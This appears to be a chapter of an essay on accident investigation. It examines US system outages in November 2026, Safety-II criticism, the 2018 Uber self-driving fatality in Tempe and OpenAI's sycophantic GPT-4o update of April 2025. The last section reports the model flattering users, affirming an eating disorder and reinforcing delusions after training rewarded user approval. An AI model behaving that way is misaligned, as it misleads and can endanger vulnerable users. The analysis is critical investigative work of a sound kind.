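Several large American computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the explanations of three organisations, none of which blamed AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, later added details.

| Date | What failed | The organisation's explanation |
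|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and Teams services, for nearly 24 hours | A software bug introduced in July, more traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Radar and communications at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres | A flood of data, which the FAA later traced to a router installation |
| 16 November | Chase's online banking and payments, for hours | A software bug |

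On the evening of 16 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. His source was a technology industry contact he would not name. In the same interview he called the incidents "all individually unrelated", which is hard to reconcile with a common cause. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by the next day he was describing new technology pushed on top of very old computers.

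A more specific explanation followed on 18 November. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified network had also failed, told members of Congress that the outages came from hurried fixes for security flaws that AI models had found. Three unnamed people described these conversations to the Washington Sun. On this account, AI contributed indirectly by giving people far more repairs to make, while attackers could find the same flaws.

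There is good evidence for the pressure. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. More fixes can cause more outages even if nobody becomes less careful. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a bank, at least one fix would do so in about 16 per cent of months with 170 fixes and about 75 per cent of months with 1,400. Shorter tests would make this worse, and Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully.

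The evidence that such fixes caused these particular outages is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched fixes to the NSA and bank outages, but may have been relying on the same private briefings as the newspaper. The fact-checking site Crosscheck says in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) that the official explanations contradict the newspaper's account. That conclusion is too strong for Chase, where an FBI official traced the disruption to a software release earlier that day. A buggy release could well have been a security fix, though nobody has shown publicly that this one was.

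Perhaps the outages only looked like a wave. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failing services, received 6.4 million American reports in a week. But its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, according to *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026).

### The router in El Dorado

Much more is public about the FAA's outage, which had no obvious connection to AI or security fixes. The FAA halted departures across the country on the afternoon of 13 November, and traffic resumed at 8.15 p.m. Eastern time. The trouble involved a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was upgrading the network. About 1,000 connection attempts flooded the network every four or five seconds.

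The parties disagree about the cause, and each has placed the main fault outside its own organisation. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's maker had said earlier in November that the device worked as the installer had configured it. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that it was "our vendor's error".

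The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave the most detailed account in Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control system disruptions* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. On 13 November a technician again had trouble configuring it because of a fault in the main fibre line, which he did not know about. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off the flood on a backup copper line.

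"Forced it through" is how someone who knows the outcome would describe it. L3Harris says it has moved thousands of sites from copper to fibre, largely without interrupting service, so an investigator could compare El Dorado with those. If technicians often press on when they have trouble with a router, and this normally works, then the technician did what he had learned on the job. The remedy would be a line test before installation, or a limit on how many messages one site can send. If technicians usually stop and check the line, the investigator needs to find out why he did not. One possible reason is that this was already the second visit. None of the public accounts includes this comparison.

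The four potentials also apply to what happened after the mistake. CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026) reported that the contractor took several hours to locate the source. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, so quicker detection could have limited the effects of the same installation error to a local nuisance. On the potential to learn, Hanson notes that an outage in 2009 delayed 820 flights, and that a government inspector traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of L3Harris's predecessors.

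Officials did look beyond the technician. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy admitted that the monitoring was inadequate and that the FAA should have supervised the contractor far better, then asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. He also promised that this particular incident would not happen again. He may be right, since the FAA has switched off the relevant function on more than 60 other routers, but the next outage may have a different cause.

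### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has her own method of investigation, which suits cases such as the intrusion into Hugging Face. She co-edited the 2006 book that named resilience engineering, but has become one of the strongest critics of Safety-II. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I misdescribes what safety engineers do. Since the 1950s, engineers in fields such as aviation and defence have analysed hazards before building a system, and designed it to prevent or contain them. Hollnagel instead portrays safety engineers as waiting for accidents and then looking for a broken part or a careless person.

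Leveson also rejects the idea that safety means things going right. A factory can meet every production target while leaking poison into a river, and a missile that fails to launch may be safe. Whether an action is safe depends on its context, so an engineer has to specify which losses are unacceptable and what would lead to them, and cannot count successes instead. She also worries that praising people's ability to adapt leaves operators to make up for bad design. A later version, *Safety III* (2026), calls Safety-II the opposite of the systems engineering approach and cites radiation therapy as an area of health care that has begun to use modern safety engineering.

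She seems to be right about the history. Hollnagel's picture of Safety-I fits a hospital that counts incident reports much better than it fits aircraft design. The Apache case also supports her, since a simple rule about trying changes on one server first would have protected the site without heroics by the engineers.

Defenders of Safety-II can reply that it adds to the older methods, as Hollnagel and colleagues wrote in their health-care paper, and that design never covers everything. This reply is strong for software. One company mentioned by the SNAFUcatchers changed its website up to twenty times a day, so there was no finished design to analyse. The SNAFUcatchers also argue that companies had outages despite design reviews and thorough testing. This argument is weaker because they count only the faults that got through, and by Safety-II's own reasoning they should also count the faults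 that testing stopped.

### Cooper and the evidence

The safety psychologist Dominic Cooper criticises Safety-II and related ideas, which their supporters call the "New View", for a different reason. In his position paper *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), he argues that consultants and academics have promoted these ideas to industry with very little evidence that they reduce injuries. He also wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet challenged them academically. Leveson had, but Cooper's claim suggests that little criticism had reached people working in the field.

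Supporters can answer that serious accidents are too rare for a simple test. If 1 job in 10,000 fails, a trial would need about 470,000 jobs in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new method had halved the failure rate. The rarity of accidents makes proof hard to get, but it does not show that the method works, and a company could use the same excuse for any safety programme.

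Software companies are in a better position to test new kinds of review because they have frequent minor outages and good records. They could introduce the reviews in randomly chosen teams, then compare those teams with others on how often faults recur and how long repairs take. The New York workshop showed in detail how engineers deal with trouble, which is useful for deciding what to ask them, but it did not test whether asking makes the next outage less likely.

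Putting the theory into practice has also proved difficult. Verhagen, De Vos and Sujan (2022) discuss the difficulty in healthcare in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, and safety staff in other industries struggle to decide when to enforce a rule and when to let people depart from it. Until someone runs better comparisons, the case for studying successful work rests mainly on what investigators learn from it in particular investigations. L3Harris could start studying successful work at El Dorado with little effort, by asking its other technicians what they do when a router will not configure.

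## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an automated test vehicle. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, but accident investigators also found serious faults at Uber and among its regulators.

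### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This sequence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
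| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
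| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected Herzberg in good time, but for more than four seconds it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore lost the record of her movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles in the next lane to continue along it. Uber had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

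Uber added the delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a collision was so close that only very hard braking could prevent it, the system held off braking for one second, without warning the driver, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

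When the delay began, Herzberg was about 70 feet ahead. Based on police braking tests, the car needed roughly that distance to stop from 43 mph under full braking. Full braking at that moment might not have prevented the collision, but any impact would have been at far less than the actual 39 mph.

### Uber's decisions before the crash

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a simpler tablet for the recording, which let it run more cars. *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, by Vasquez's lawyers Kratter and Morrison, quotes a company spokesman who told the New York Times that the second person had been there purely for data, not safety. If managers believed this, they removed a safeguard without realising it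 was one. A colleague in the next seat might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it awkward to keep looking at a phone.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British centre, also found that the car either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly. After the crash Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

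Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its drivers to expect pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to expect them.

Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. In the eleven months to February 2018 they still caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss such drivers, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

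### Four levels of human failure

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a scheme for sorting findings like these. Scott Shappell and Doug Wiegmann developed it after human error turned out to be a primary cause of about 80 per cent of flight accidents in the US Navy and Marine Corps. It turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a checklist of 19 categories on four levels. The NTSB did not use it for Tempe, but most of its findings fit:

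| HFACS level | What it covers | Findings in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule violations by the people doing the work | Vasquez looked down instead of watching the road |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The state of those people, their equipment and their surroundings | Many uneventful trips, no colleague in the car, and no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Unsafe supervision | How supervisors plan, check and correct the work | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings and enforced the phone ban unevenly |
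| Organisational influences | Senior managers' decisions about resources, procedures and priorities | No safety plan, one driver instead of two, and Volvo's braking switched off |

The scheme is useful because an investigator who has filled in the first row must still fill in three more, but it leaves out causes outside the company. Arizona required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car. After California threatened legal action over Uber's unlicensed tests there in December 2016, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company, saying "California may not want you, but we do." The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a factor in the crash. Some later versions of HFACS add a level for outside influences, and Rasmussen's AcciMap has a row for government.

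HFACS also handles the software poorly because it classifies human failures. The system driving the car appears only as part of Vasquez's working conditions, so an investigator could complete the table without asking why Uber's program discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. The investigator could also easily overlook the street's design. The central reservation next to the crash site had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath, although there were signs against crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

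### Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

Vasquez was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, asked why anyone would do this and answered that she had already made the same trip 73 times successfully.

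The NTSB calls this automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The studies the NTSB cites found the same pattern in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation, which suggests that it isn't a character fault, though the term sounds like one. The psychologists Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman reported in 1982 that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making an automated system more reliable can therefore make the person monitoring it less likely to catch the failures that remain.

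A driver's own experience is also a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a driver has to intervene in an emergency once in every 1,000 trips round a route. A driver who makes 73 trips would have a 93 per cent chance of never seeing such an emergency. But Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so at that rate the company would have seen about 50. Uber was in a much better position than Vasquez to know how often its drivers had to intervene.

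The research explains wandering attention better than it explains a decision to watch television, which the NTSB and the police thought Vasquez was doing. In either case, the research casts doubt on a safety plan that depends on one person staying alert for hours. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

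### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment", because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's inadequate oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine.

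The facts did not require the board to rank the causes this way. If Volvo's braking had been on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg, so switching it off meets the same test for a cause as Vasquez's inattention. The board's wording follows the old habit of choosing the last human failure before the accident as the cause, and Landsberg even repeated in his statement the claim that driver error plays a part in over 90 per cent of crashes. But the board addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, government bodies and an association of state vehicle officials, and none to drivers.

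Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years' supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

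Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at. Records show that her personal phone was streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show, throughout the trip. Kratter and Morrison say that this phone lay on the passenger seat, that she was only listening to it, and that the phone by her knee was a work phone on which Uber required her to follow messages from headquarters. If so, Uber expected drivers to read a phone even though its written policy banned phones. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat and that she was using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data did not support her claim that she was using it. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled the question.

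They also argued that Vasquez might not have been able to stop in time. Herzberg should have been visible for 3.9 seconds on the straight road, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so they concluded that Vasquez had only 1.8 seconds to react. This understates her time, because a braking car covers much less ground in 2.1 seconds than a car at full speed. The car was 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop. At 44 mph, the remaining 173 feet gave her about 2.6 seconds to react. An attentive driver would therefore not have had to respond instantly, although *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to do so.

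It is less certain how early such a driver would have noticed Herzberg. In a police test four nights later, an officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but that officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a way in which people in Vasquez's position can be blamed. A moral crumple zone forms when people wrongly attribute responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to a person who had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone, in EPIC's summary, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. A good example is the press conference after Three Mile Island at which Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators for the accident.

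The idea only partly fits Tempe. Vasquez had no say in the braking delay or the staffing, and the car warned her too late to help. But she could have taken control at any time, and she decided where to look. She was partly responsible for the death, and she was the only one convicted of a crime. The focus on her made it easy to overlook that Uber had made her the last safeguard and then hardly checked whether she was doing the job.

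### Just culture and the problem of responsibility

Just-culture policies are supposed to divide responsibility more fairly. They commonly distinguish an honest slip, a risky habit whose danger the person no longer notices, and conscious disregard of a serious risk. Managers respond to a slip with support and better equipment, respond to a risky habit with coaching and a look at what encourages it, and reserve punishment for conscious disregard. Reading messages because an employer insists on it would be a risky habit at most. Watching television against a known rule comes much closer to conscious disregard, though even that could feel safe after 73 uneventful trips.

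Reason helped to popularise a useful test, which is to ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing. A company can adopt this test as policy, but its policy does not bind a prosecutor. Uber could have answered the question from its recordings. Its few checks caught 18 drivers, which suggests that phone use was not rare, but the NTSB's report gives detailed figures on gaze only for Vasquez. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether she was unusually careless or was just the driver on duty when the software failed.

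The main objection to the organisational view is that it leaves nobody responsible. If Vasquez looked away because Uber left her alone, Uber left her alone so that it could test more cars, and Arizona allowed this in order to attract jobs, then it can seem that nobody is to blame. Her lawyer came close to this argument at the sentencing when he said, "There's responsibility involving everybody here," as 12News reported.

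The objection was wrong about Vasquez, whom the court convicted despite the NTSB's findings about Uber. It has more force against the NTSB's description of the company. The NTSB attributed Uber's failures to its "inadequate safety culture". Nobody can question a culture in court, but particular managers decided to send drivers out alone and to switch off Volvo's braking. Investigators studying an organisation can answer much of the objection by stating which office made each decision and what its staff knew at the time.

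Supporters of the organisational view usually reply that explaining an act and judging it are separate tasks. A safety investigator wants to prevent the next death and can recommend a remedy on the balance of the evidence. A criminal court has to decide whether a person broke the law, which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. American law partly separates the two tasks. Under the NTSB's rules, its investigations do not determine liability, and a statute bars its reports from civil lawsuits for damages. The NTSB also uses "probable cause" to mean the main explanation of an accident, whereas prosecutors use it to mean enough evidence to bring a charge.

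The police and the NTSB had separate questions to answer in Tempe, but the NTSB used streaming records that the police had obtained. If the police confused the two phones, as the defence claims, the NTSB's statement of probable cause is also partly wrong. The defence also wanted the NTSB's findings put before the grand jury, and argued that inattention cannot be grossly negligent if it is a typical effect of automation. That argument goes too far, because common behaviour can still be very careless. But negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do in the same situation, and jurors can hardly judge that without knowing how people perform when they monitor a machine for hours.

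An explanation is not an excuse, but a fair judgement requires a good explanation first. Prosecution can make that explanation harder to get, because a driver who expects charges has good reason not to tell a safety investigator about using a phone.

### Driverless cars in 2026

Some taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so investigators of their crashes can no longer stop at blaming the driver. In 2021 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It can investigate possible defects and seek a recall. The NTSB fully investigates selected crashes but can only recommend changes, while states such as California can suspend a company's permit.

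Researchers compare these cars with human drivers by counting crashes of similar severity per million miles, and they try to match the cities and types of road. They rely mainly on injury crashes because deaths are too rare. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower. Even a fleet with fewer crashes overall than human drivers could be worse at avoiding people who cross away from a crosswalk.

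## The ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the American company OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the AI model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model praised users extravagantly and agreed with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. Some answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations that celebrated hunger.

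In Tempe, investigators could start from a driver who looked away and a program that discarded data it needed, but at OpenAI the software ran as intended and staff carried out their usual review. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out almost immediately and explained little beyond the company's excessive attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 2 May, explains the training and the review in detail. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same name, compared this second account to a good outage postmortem.

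### Training on approval

After a model's initial training, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and several reward signals score them. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The training program then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model's behaviour therefore depends on how much weight engineers give each signal.

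The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people who ask for advice know at once whether they enjoyed reading it, and often can't check whether it is right. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that users may reward agreeable answers rather than correct ones.

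Even a slight preference for flattery can push a model towards it during training. Suppose people ask about bad business plans, and 60 per cent of them approve of a candid answer while 70 per cent approve of a flattering one. Most people approve of candour, but training still favours flattery because it scores higher. If the old version flattered 10 per cent of these people and the new one flatters 90 per cent, approval rises from 61 to 69 per cent.

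Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and it added more recent data. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This could happen as in a made-up example where the main signal gives a candid answer 10 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 4 points to the flattering answer. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 6 points higher, so an engineer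 who tests the changes one at a time sees nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher.

OpenAI could measure how much each change contributed by training a version of the model with every combination of the three. That would take eight versions, while ten changes would take 1,024. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either of its accounts, and it presents its explanation in the May account only as an early assessment.

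Perrow would expect a complex system to have sound parts that interact badly. But OpenAI also tested the finished model, which included all the changes and already had the fault. With a test for flattery, its engineers could have caught the fault without predicting the interaction that caused it.

### The evidence for launching

In the review, the new version looked good in offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, and in a trial with a small number of users. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length and judged how it behaved, which the company calls a "vibe check".

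According to OpenAI, some of these testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and flatter users. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, three of whom said the team had set up a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the Times's sources are right, some staff had identified the problem before the launch, and OpenAI's account makes their warning sound vaguer than it was.

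The user trial could not have settled the matter, because it applied the same standard as the new training signal. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in a trial that measures whether users like it. In the business-plan example, the trial would show an improvement of 8 percentage points, all of it due to the fault. Operators and supervisors at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, because they relied on the same gauge.

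Averages also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if all 70 had disliked the new version, the overall approval rate would have fallen by at most 0.07 percentage points, and some of them may well have liked it more than other users did.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had produced a test that a model had to pass before release. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so sycophancy could be measured.

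Without a test for sycophancy, the testers were in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, who had to prove that flying was unsafe. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and it now calls this the wrong decision.

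Whether the decision was reasonable at the time depends partly on how often testers had raised such doubts before. Managers had some reason to discount the warning if testers had found something slightly off about most earlier updates and no harm had followed, but discounting it is much harder to defend if testers rarely objected. OpenAI doesn't provide this history. It also says throughout that "we" decided, which avoids blaming an individual but leaves out which office had the final say.

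OpenAI also says little about commercial pressure in its accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version. OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" only in a general list of what such trials measure. An investigator taking the organisational view would want to know whether the return rate influenced the launch decision, and what would have happened if the testers had loved the model but fewer users had come back.

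### The rollback

The recovery went much better than the review. Users complained publicly at once, and BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem before the weekend ended. Staff had been watching early feedback since Friday. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

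OpenAI could respond quickly because it had kept a usable older model and had a quick partial remedy to apply while it prepared the full one. Other companies would benefit from doing both. In Hollnagel's terms, OpenAI had good potential to respond but poor potential to monitor, because it relied on users to notice the problem. They noticed because the flattery was absurd enough to mock.

Milder flattery had attracted much less attention. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

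The rollback removed the behaviour people were mocking but probably left a weaker form of it in place for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as the update from late March, which OpenAI kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a different version. But Altman said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which suggests that the trouble began before 25 April.

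### Causes and remedies

OpenAI's two accounts announce a long list of changes, which match the causes it named unevenly:

| Cause named by OpenAI | Remedy announced | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term feedback counted for too much | Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | A person who depends on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied for a long time |
| Changes that looked good separately did harm together | Treat no launch as small, and announce even subtle changes | No promise to find out which combinations cause trouble |
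| No sycophancy test before release | Add one | It covers only this fault |
| User trials did not measure sycophancy | Improve the trials | No details of what they will measure |
| Good numbers outweighed the testers' doubts | Let behaviour problems block a launch, even without firm numbers | Nothing on who decides |

The remedy that addresses the testers' doubts is the most valuable, because it could also catch faults that nobody has thought to test for. But it is the easiest to abandon, since a manager under pressure can always dismiss a particular doubt as too vague.

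Most of the May remedies concern detecting a bad model and deciding whether to release it. None of them changes the reward signals, although OpenAI had promised in April to revise how training uses feedback, and later told the Wall Street Journal that it had limited the influence of user feedback. In April it also promised to let users choose between personalities. That suits someone who is merely annoyed by flattery, but a person developing a delusion may choose the most agreeable personality.

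### What changed in later releases

When OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025, it published measurements of sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's findings that the standard version did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages, and that sycophancy in early live use fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. In October OpenAI updated the model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations and introduces new tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI ran all these measurements itself, but psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. They said it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a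 long conversation.

OpenAI still faced pressure to make its models please users. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and had forgotten their rapport (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026), and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In a December memo Altman asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

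OpenAI clearly changed what it measures, but there is much less evidence that it changed who can stop a release. According to the report that Low reposted, executives in December overruled employees who wanted to delay a model called GPT-5.2 to improve it. The report doesn't say that these employees were worried about safety, so it is only weak evidence that the old habit survived. If OpenAI had postponed a launch because testers objected, even though the numbers looked good, that would be better evidence that the habit had changed.

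### Harm, and the question of intent

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot account for all of these cases, as it was fully available for only a few days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argued soon after the rollback that the update had made an existing pattern much worse.

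People also disagree about how much of the harm ChatGPT caused. OpenAI says it is unclear whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2024, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so this result alone does not show whether heavy use caused those outcomes.

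Prosecutors and families have since argued that the flattery was no accident. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, describes sycophancy as a feature that dates to 2025 and was "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". It seeks to hold Altman personally liable. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, most of the private lawsuits instead claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, in May 2024, despite internal warnings about sycophancy. Eight more states sued in October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abusing that trust. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users.

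Florida's complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions. A former OpenAI safety researcher's study of one man's conversations is stronger evidence. ChatGPT had encouraged the man's belief that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and the researcher found that it flattered him in 91 per cent of its messages.

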